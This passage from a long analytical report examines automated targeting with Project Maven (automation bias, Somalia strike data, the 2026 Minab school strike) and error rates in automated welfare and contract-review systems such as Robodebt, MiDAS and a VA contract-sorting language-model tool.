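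Baker also assumes that the team of 20 would make all 1,000 decisions, but Probasco writes of "firing units", which could involve many more people. The decisions also don't all need equal time. If 800 of the 1,000 were obvious false alarms that took 10 seconds each to dismiss, the team would have more than five minutes for each of the other 200. And if staff had checked a fixed target months earlier, 72 seconds might be enough to confirm that nothing had changed, though not to establish what a building is.

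One officer estimated to Manson that a single person could handle up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. At those rates, making 1,000 decisions an hour would take 13 officers with Maven and 34 without it.

This gain of less than threefold is much smaller than the supposed hundredfold saving in staff, which suggests that signing off targets was never the main bottleneck. Officers approved targets quickly even before Maven because they relied on work others had already done. The hidden safeguard, if there was one, was more likely in that earlier work than in the two-minute sign-off.

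Forty-five seconds is longer than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers described spending on some suspects in Gaza. But decisions made at such a pace can become mechanical. Kraus quotes an officer's account of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### Will people catch the software's mistakes?

Experiments on automation bias give some reason for concern, but they don't support the idea that people simply obey computers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. Participants gave a first answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Giving up a correct answer because the algorithm disagrees shows automation bias, while rejecting good advice because it came from an algorithm shows the opposite failing, algorithm aversion.

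People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. If soldiers respond the same way, a short introductory course on Maven could make some of them worse at checking it.

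Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and judged better when to trust the algorithm. The researchers suggest that military training may explain this, but say they cannot prove it.

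The result is encouraging but limited. With groups of this size, a gap of less than about seven percentage points in how often people followed bad advice could easily be chance. The 45 percent of invited cadets who volunteered spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, with no queue of targets and no commander asking for more. They took the test in May 2025, about two years after the public did. Chatbots became common in between, and the earlier study had found that familiarity with AI changes how people use its advice, so some of the cadets' advantage may come from taking the test later rather than from their training.

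More accurate software can make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose software mislabels 40 of every 100 objects and wary analysts catch 90 percent of the mistakes, so 4 get through. If better software mislabels only 5, but analysts trust it and catch just 40 percent, 3 get through. The software makes one-eighth as many mistakes, but the final error rate falls by only a quarter. If the team then handles ten times as many objects, 7.5 times as many mistakes get through.

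Both failings have happened. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missile crews trusted the computer's classification over conflicting evidence and helped shoot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that reading under stress.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that putting a person in front of a machine does not guarantee safety. She notes that Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches because the computer handles the launch better than they do. But engineers can test a launch many times and know at once whether it worked. A targeting team may never learn who was in a building, so it has much less basis for deciding when to defer to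 the computer.

### The targets nobody sees

Even a careful commander cannot check options that the software never shows. Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls this the "triage trap". In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several possible targets and picks the wrong one because the computer ranks it first. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the others, and the commander can only approve or reject what is left. The missing option might be another building, a different explanation of the same evidence, or waiting.

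In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was monitoring a hotel's cameras for a member of the opposing team, who left by a side door with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The software did not recognise him and moved that camera's video down the list, below more confident matches. An analyst found him only after another sensor suggested he had left and someone rewound the recording.

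Talbert offers an argument and an anecdote, not a measurement of how often this happens. Human staff also left things out, and far more of them when most drone video went unwatched. But a commander could ask an analyst what other options had been considered. With Maven, a commander can find out only if the system keeps the rejected options and makes them easy to find. Talbert's concern applies directly to the ranked list of weapons, since an officer comparing three ways to strike a building may already have stopped asking whether to strike it.

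### Somalia before and after December 2017

Somalia is a rare case in which strikes can be compared before and after Maven arrived. The United States had been attacking al-Shabaab, a jihadist group there, for more than a decade. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) uses Manson's reporting to date Maven's arrival at an airbase in Somalia to December 2017. He compares the strikes that Airwars recorded in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per 100 strikes.

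| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher toll per strike. In the coalition's war in Iraq and Syria in 2017, by contrast, most of the increase came from deadlier bombing.

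The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weak. With so few strikes, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 about a quarter of the time, even if the true risk of harming civilians had stayed the same. The counts are also uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reports that Airwars had found 61 events in Somalia since 2007 in which American forces allegedly harmed civilians. Only 31 of them had either confirmation from the military or at least two credible sources.

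It can also be unclear whose aircraft dropped the bombs. Horn Diplomat cites a United Nations analysis of 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, of which 14 were "US supported". Airwars attributes 64 strikes to the United States over a similar period. The two sources may define an American strike differently, but a mistake in the earlier count would change the size of the increase.

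The larger problem is that American rules changed first. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

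The timing fits the new rules better than Maven. Two of the five strikes examined in Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) took place in October and November 2017, before Maven arrived, and a third took place on 6 December. Amnesty alleged that the five strikes killed 14 civilians. US Africa Command maintained at the time that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*.

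Kraus recounts that the special operations troops in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it. It can hardly have caused a rise in strikes during that time. The troops gradually came to use it with a contractor's help, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

Starting the comparison in April 2017 would be fairer because the looser rules would apply throughout, but that would leave only about eight months before Maven arrived, with few strikes to count. A better test would identify which strikes used the software, but the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Shabibi is right that the data gives no sign that Maven reduced harm, though it also doesn't establish that Maven increased harm, and the looser rules are more likely to be the main cause.

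At least one of the mistakes in Somalia had familiar human causes. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* describes a secret military investigation of a 2018 strike. The investigation found faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced, but the investigator concluded that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement.

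### How the software could prevent mistakes

Maven's defenders argue that the old process was dangerous as well as slow. Probasco describes it as manual and full of opportunities for error, from collecting the data to matching weapons with targets. If 1 in 500 data transfers introduces a typing error and each target's data is transferred eight times, about 1.6 percent of targets will have at least one error. A shared system could remove almost all of these errors without anyone having to think faster.

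Combining records can also reveal what no single office knew. An earlier Palantir system in Afghanistan showed that American troops had raided the same place at least 20 times. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which draws on thousands of incidents from several wars, describes a pilot who matched a threat report to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly troops. Software that kept the report and the location together might have prevented this.

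Others expect better detection to save lives. In August 2021 an American drone killed 10 civilians in Kabul in a strike that did not use Maven. One member of the Maven team later claimed that the civilians would have survived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Nobody can test that claim, but for it to be true, the software would have had to recognise the civilians, and an officer would have had to be willing to call off the strike as a result.

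Finding something that people missed can also lead to a mistaken strike. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had overlooked. The ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that a survivor named Barakat said he and two friends were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim. If he told the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody had established who was in it.

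The strongest argument for Maven is that it can free people from copying data, giving them more time for questions like that one. As with Israel's software, this works only if commanders use the time for checking. Army leaders' goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests other priorities. So do Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts in early 2026. According to Air Force Times, he reduced the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians by about 90 percent and Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one.

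## Iran, 2026: the strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American headquarters used Maven to manage their strikes. About an hour after the attack began, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base, and an American database still listed it as military. Slower staff work might not have prevented the mistake, because the record had been wrong for about ten years, and for most of that time staff were under no pressure to work quickly.

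### A thousand targets in a day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Some accounts attribute the first day's total to the United States alone, and it is unclear how many of the 13,000 targets Israel struck. The monthly total averages about 430 a day, almost exactly Israel's pace in its first five weeks of bombing Gaza.

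Albergotti's sources said the United States had compiled its list of Iranian targets over decades. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the language model Claude, which Palantir had built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Picking targets from an existing list takes far less work than establishing what each building is. At the ordinary pace of American vetting, 20 targets every ten working days, the intelligence agencies would need almost two years to check 1,000. They had longer than that to check the base at Minab, which had been on file for more than a decade. So we can't infer from the first day's pace how much time anyone had to check a particular building.

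By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that this large target bank was "mostly exhausted". Faster targeting seems to have hastened the shortage rather than prevented it.

A faster force can make fewer mistakes in total if its speed shortens the war, but that had not happened in Iran. *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the DoD Inspector General's report to Congress on the campaign of that name, records a ceasefire on 7 April but adds that hostilities were continuing at the end of June. On 23 July American forces completed a 13th consecutive night of strikes, according to Singh (2026), in *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran*. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November.

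### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base inside one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a 2018 image of the school with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

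*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) identifies the base next to the school as the compound of a missile brigade in the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The United States had good reason to keep a file on the base, but the file still showed the school building as part of it.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement was years late, and Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing problems with the system in 2020.

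CNN later reported that senior commanders had received warnings that some of the intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date. Two of its sources, cited by Common Dreams, said the commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists much at the start of the war. Analysts updated some, but not all, of the information before the strikes began.

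The attack on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. The school was hit at 10.45, according to a statement by the provincial governor cited by Amnesty International UK. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present and that three missiles struck in rapid succession. The missiles apparently hit where they were aimed. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) found damage that suggested a precision attack on the whole complex, with the school as one of several buildings hit. A more accurate weapon would therefore not have helped. An attack at night might have spared most of the children, even with the same targeting error.

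President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. But on 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that an American military investigation had preliminarily concluded that the United States carried out the strike.

### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 156 to about 180. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) mention a total in passing. *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), by the human rights group HRA, gives a figure for children only. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) separates pupils from staff. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* has the most careful count, because the group spent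 months establishing the names and identities of the dead.

| Who reports it | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| O'Connor | 156 | 120 children |
| Airwars | 157 | 123 children and 34 adults, including 26 staff |
| Woodcock and Dorsey | At least 157 | 120 pupils and at least 26 staff; at least 95 people wounded |
| Michigan Public | At least 165 | Many of them children |
| HRA | At least 168 children | 110 people injured |
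| Bloomberg Government | About 180 | None |

The Airwars figure is a minimum, since it leaves out anyone the group could not identify. But if HRA's figure were right, at least 45 children who died would be missing from the Airwars list, which seems unlikely after months of research. Early reports may have counted adults as children or listed some victims twice. Amnesty International could not send anyone to Minab and said it could not independently confirm the toll.

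### Bad records, haste or too much trust in Maven

The first explanation was human error. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, saying they had missed changes in satellite images and overlooked public information about the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can search far more material than a human staff.

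However, his sources mostly described how the process normally works, not what happened to this target. They said reviewers would have looked at the list again in the last 24 to 48 hours and sent anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images. They did not know whether anyone had asked for one.

In June, The Decoder, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, added that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the one the military uses for targets. This changes the March account, because at least one person had noticed the school. The organisation had done the slow work that found the error but had no way to use the result.

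Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the jobs. Shanahan helped bring AI into the military, so he may be inclined to blame the older system. But if he is right, some of the skilled labour had disappeared before Maven arrived.

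The third account came in September, when Bloomberg described the findings of the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan, officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, old images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The pace of the campaign gave staff much less time to choose targets than in past wars, and they used Maven to do in minutes what had taken hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about the Minab site, but it did not.

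Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI overstates the findings, because AI was one of several causes. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After the strike, though, the company gave Maven the ability to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people had missed. If Maven lacked this ability in February, the staff were relying on it for a check it could not perform.

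This would be a form of automation bias, which includes overlooking a problem because a computer gave no warning, as well as accepting a computer's wrong answer. At Minab, staff may have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had described much the same risk.

It is also unclear how the school got onto the first day's target list. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the building had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets". Both accounts could be true if software assembled the first day's list from old entries. In that case, the software would have copied an old mistake, and the people who approved the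 list would have had a last chance to catch it.

These explanations are compatible. The old database explains why the record was wrong, and the commanders' hurry explains why nobody corrected it in time. Trust in Maven may explain why it seemed safe to leave it uncorrected. The reports differ mainly on how much each factor mattered.

### The unreleased review

Most of the detail about causes still comes from anonymous officials. The military opened a formal investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside Central Command. CNN reported, in a story carried by KEYT, that the general had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had kept it since. On 19 May Cooper told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school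 strike*).

In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). O'Connor found that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

Central Command had also not ordered the usual intelligence review by early July. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, in The Jerusalem Post, cites CNN's sources as saying that staff completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week. In the third stage, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally examine everything known about a strike and its effects. One source said this stage could not take place during the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the agency's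 assessment undermined Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. That assessment angered Hegseth and the White House, and the agency's director lost his job.

Whatever the reason, the delay mattered in practice because Central Command let only a few officers see the interviews with the people involved in the strike, while other commanders who could have used them were still attacking Iran. Investigators had apparently found out a great deal, unlike in 2003, when the failed strikes on Iraqi leaders continued because nobody had found out what was wrong.

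### Forty staff, then nine

Before the war began, Hegseth had cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. That is a 78 percent cut. The often-quoted figure of about 90 percent appears to cover civilian-harm staff across the whole department, which Erfan says was left with fewer than 20. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, confirms that only one of the ten people on Central Command's own team remained.

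ProPublica reports that Trump officials also stalled a plan to reduce civilian deaths, which had been close to implementation. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully implemented any of its required civilian-protection measures, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). A separate office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026).

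No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan. We don't know whether a full staff would have reviewed it. But ten people could plausibly have reviewed every target on the first day's list. At half an hour per target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or 50 hours per person. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than 12 weeks.

These teams were an open safeguard, because the Pentagon had created them to prevent this kind of harm. Their loss makes Minab harder to use as evidence about hidden safeguards. The staff cuts also coincided with faster software, pressure to start on time and a defence secretary who promised "no stupid rules of engagement". If the missing reviewers would have caught the error, the main lesson is that governments should not dismiss their safety staff, and that lesson has little to do with how fast targets are produced.

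### Would more time have saved the school?

The best argument that more time would not have helped is that the mistake had already lasted for years. The fence was up by 2016. American rules from that year said staff should recheck the images and maps behind a target every five years, so two rechecks should have come due before the war. People did review the building, but the entry stayed the same. A slower process with the same database and reviewers could easily have left the school on the list for another ten years.

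Planners may not have needed newer images. *The New York Times* found that they had used images that were seven years old. If that is accurate, the images dated from about 2019, when the playground and the football pitch were already there, so someone who asked what the building was might have found the answer in the old file. Images of that age would also have broken the older American rules, which required images no more than 180 days old for a collateral damage estimate, even with an extension. Staff would then have skipped an explicit requirement, and the idea of a hidden safeguard isn't needed to explain why that was dangerous.

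The analyst's 2019 note suggests the opposite. Its author, who was presumably not rushing to finish a strike list, looked at the site and noticed that it had changed. Baker thinks organisations lose this kind of observation when they remove slow work. But it protected nobody, because it never reached the people who could act on it. In Belgrade, too, an analyst had doubts about the target before the strike and could not get them across, even though that campaign was much slower.

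CNN's account of the ignored warnings is stronger evidence that time mattered. If commanders skipped the checks to avoid delaying the lists, the schedule contributed to the strike. But the check that would have found the school was not especially slow. If a search of public maps and business listings took five minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or roughly one working day for ten people. Many Iranian bases are probably close to schools, clinics or mosques, so the search would also produce false alarms. If it flagged 100 targets and each took two hours to resolve, the same ten people would need another two and a half working days.

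The inspector general's report describes months of moving ships, aircraft and troops into position before the attack, which left ample time for four days of checking. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and such a short check does seem feasible. Minab therefore supports the claim that someone needs to review each target using fresh evidence and be able to remove it from the list. It gives little support to the broader claim that target production must be slow to be safe.

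The Pentagon probably has records that would settle much of this, and the most useful would be the results of the checks that analysts finished before the war. Suppose analysts rechecked 300 old entries and removed 15 because the buildings had become civilian. Another 300 similar entries that nobody rechecked would then contain about 15 more, and commanders would have had good reason to wait. If analysts had removed none, skipping the remaining checks would look less reckless, and the failure at Minab would look more like bad luck.

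Other records could help distinguish between the remaining explanations. Computer logs should show whether anybody opened the school's file in the last 48 hours, for how long and with which images. If a reviewer saw a recent picture and still approved the target, lack of time is a weaker explanation than poor attention or training. If nobody opened the file, investigators need to know whether the staff ran out of time or believed Maven had already checked it. The warnings should show whether any of them concerned this building. It is also unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, a step that commanders may skip. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a new campaign.

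### What one disaster says about the error rate

One known strike on the wrong building among 1,000 targets gives an error rate of 0.1 percent. With only one event, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

The larger problem is that the world noticed Minab because so many children died. If a missile destroys an empty warehouse that analysts mistook for a missile store, the mistake may never be filmed or investigated. If 1 in 50 mistaken strikes hits a crowded building, one disaster on the first day would be consistent with 50 mistakes, or 5 percent of the targets. NATO's known case of mistaken identity in Kosovo was also one among hundreds of targets, so comparing famous disasters cannot show that the faster campaign was less accurate.

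The school strike also accounts for a small part of the civilian deaths. The Iranian Red Crescent had counted more than 1,300 by March, when The Intercept (2026) asked Central Command for its own estimate and got none. The 157 victims Airwars identified at the school are about 12 percent of that total. Some of the others may have died in similar mistakes or in attacks on real military targets where commanders had accepted the risk to civilians. Airwars said early signs pointed to a high rate of civilian harm because many American targets were in heavily populated areas, but warned that the number of targets alone could not predict that rate.

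Calculating a proper error rate requires a list of every strike, with its date, location, intended target and the country that carried it out, which the total of 13,000 does not provide. It is also unclear whether a complex like the one at Minab counts as one target or several. The period covered needs to be defined too, because the Pentagon says the operation ended on 5 May, but American attacks on Iran continued without the operation's name, as LaPorta (2026) describes in *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*.

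Investigators must then establish what each strike hit. According to Just Security, the American process starts with a report of civilian harm, which staff compare with the time and place of known operations, so mistakes that nobody reports never enter the process. Many people in Iran could not report anything because internet connections had fallen to about 1 percent of normal, according to HRA. The inspector general's first report on the war has chapters on the mission, American losses and diplomacy, but none on civilian harm. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing such harm, told O'Connor that a military that does not assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

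A random sample would avoid much of this problem, because it would include strikes that nobody has complained about. If investigators examined 500 strikes and found that 5 had hit the wrong building, the true error rate would probably be between 0.3 and 2.3 percent, or roughly 40 to 300 of the 13,000 targets. They could separately record strikes that hit the right building but also killed civilians. To learn whether speed made the targeting worse, they would also need to compare targets that staff had checked slowly with similar targets checked in a rush. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1 to 2 percent would take about 2,300 strikes in each group.

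## Welfare debts and government contracts: error rates after staff checks were removed

Armed forces publish too little for outsiders to calculate how often their targeting goes wrong. But civilian agencies have also replaced slow staff work with software, and courts, auditors and journalists have examined some of the results in detail. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system both followed fixed rules and did not use modern AI. A third system, which marked contracts for cancellation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs in 2025, used a language model.

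### How Robodebt turned annual income into debts

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. From 2004, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with income data from the tax office, and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, reports that staff investigated only the riskiest 20,000 or so because checking more by hand would have cost too much. Richard Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government.

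A compliance officer reviewed the person's file and asked them about the discrepancy. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The Robodebt royal commission described this procedure in its report, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes at length. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement.

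Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, the department stopped asking employers. Instead, it wrote to people and told them to confirm or correct the tax office's income figure. If they confirmed it or did not reply, the department spread the income evenly across the fortnights of the employment period the employer had reported. An employer could report the whole financial year, even for someone who had worked only part of it. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department demanded the difference back, often with a 10 percent penalty.

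Suppose a shop assistant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit, but her employer lists her as employed for the whole year. For simplicity, assume she can earn A$100 a fortnight before her benefit is reduced, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

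| Each fortnight on the benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She would owe A$6,435, including the penalty, although she had received exactly what the rules allowed. An officer who asked her employer for the pay records would have seen that her wages stopped halfway through the year.

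Something similar happened to a woman Glenn calls Ms H. She left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed a benefit, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. The department demanded A$5,874.53, which it later reduced to zero. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the royal commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

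In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. It had previously investigated that many cases in a year, although a notice took far less work than an investigation. It planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, 39 times the earlier annual number.

The scheme ran until November 2019. Approving a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) put the unlawful claims against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them and undertook to repay it. It also agreed to pay about A$112 million in a 2021 settlement and another A$475 million in compensation in 2026. The original budget had forecast that a package in which Robodebt was the largest part would save A$1.7 billion over five years.

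The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The law required the department to use a person's actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

### An accuracy figure that hid the errors

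Glenn's 2017 report was more favourable. He found that about 20 percent of people who received a letter owed nothing, much the same as under the old manual process. He objected to critics who called this an error rate, because these people had only had to explain a discrepancy. He concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision.

But the comparison is misleading because the department had changed how it found out that someone owed nothing. Suppose it writes to 100 people, 30 of whom have no debt. If officers check every case with employers, they clear all 30. If the department relies on replies and only 40 percent of people make contact, as in its 2015 pilots, about 12 of the 30 clear themselves and the other 18 receive false debts. The share of people found to owe nothing falls from 30 to 12 percent, so the process looks more accurate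 when it has become much worse. The unchanged 20 percent is therefore not evidence that the new process was as accurate as the old one.

By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts calculated from averaged income. If Glenn's 20 percent describes the same group, the department had calculated a debt from actual pay in only about 4 percent of cases.

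Glenn describes six complainants whose debts fell from a total of A$20,597 to A$1,717, or by 92 percent, when the department recalculated them. People with badly wrong debts were more likely to complain, so we cannot infer the typical error from these cases. Averaging also worked in some people's favour. Glenn asked whether the department had modelled how many debts would be too high or too low, and it had not. The true error rate is still unknown because the government cancelled all debts that relied on averaging instead of recalculating them.

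### Michigan's 93 percent

Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud in unemployment claims. From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, the system could issue fraud accusations and penalties without human involvement, in cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that 93 percent of the findings the state had reviewed were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count behind that percentage, 20,965 of 22,427 cases. The reviewed cases were not a random sample. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that the agency began with cases the computer had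 decided alone and left those with some staff involvement until 2017.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final results that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It had reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, for a total of about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent. If the first 22,427 cases, the source of the widely cited 93 percent figure, are among the 40,195, that batch was unusually bad, because the agency reversed about 74 percent of the remaining computer-only findings.

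People whose fraud findings were reversed may still have owed money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The computer could detect a difference between two numbers, but that did not show that someone had lied. Northern Express (2025) describes a part-time worker named Martin, whose employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned the details of the accusation only near the end.

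The gap between 85 and 44 percent suggests that investigators prevented some mistakes. But the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and the investigators' record was still poor. About halfway through its review of the investigators' cases, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454. In 72 percent of those reversals, the original decision had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter, the same basic mistake as in Robodebt. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Other reasons for reversal accounted for only about 13 percent of the cases reviewed, so the bad rule did more harm than any carelessness in applying it. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do, so some of those findings may have been correct but unproven.

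### Contracts judged on their first pages

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review all their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 hospitals, had at least 76,000 contracts. The job of sorting them went to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE, the cost-cutting group then led by Elon Musk. ProPublica reports that he had no experience in health care or government and wrote the first version of his sorting tool on his second day.

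The tool gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and asked it whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel it. The main test was whether the work directly supported patient care. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) reports that the tool sorted contracts into levels by how far they seemed to be from a patient's bedside. The model had no information about how the hospitals worked or which services the law required.

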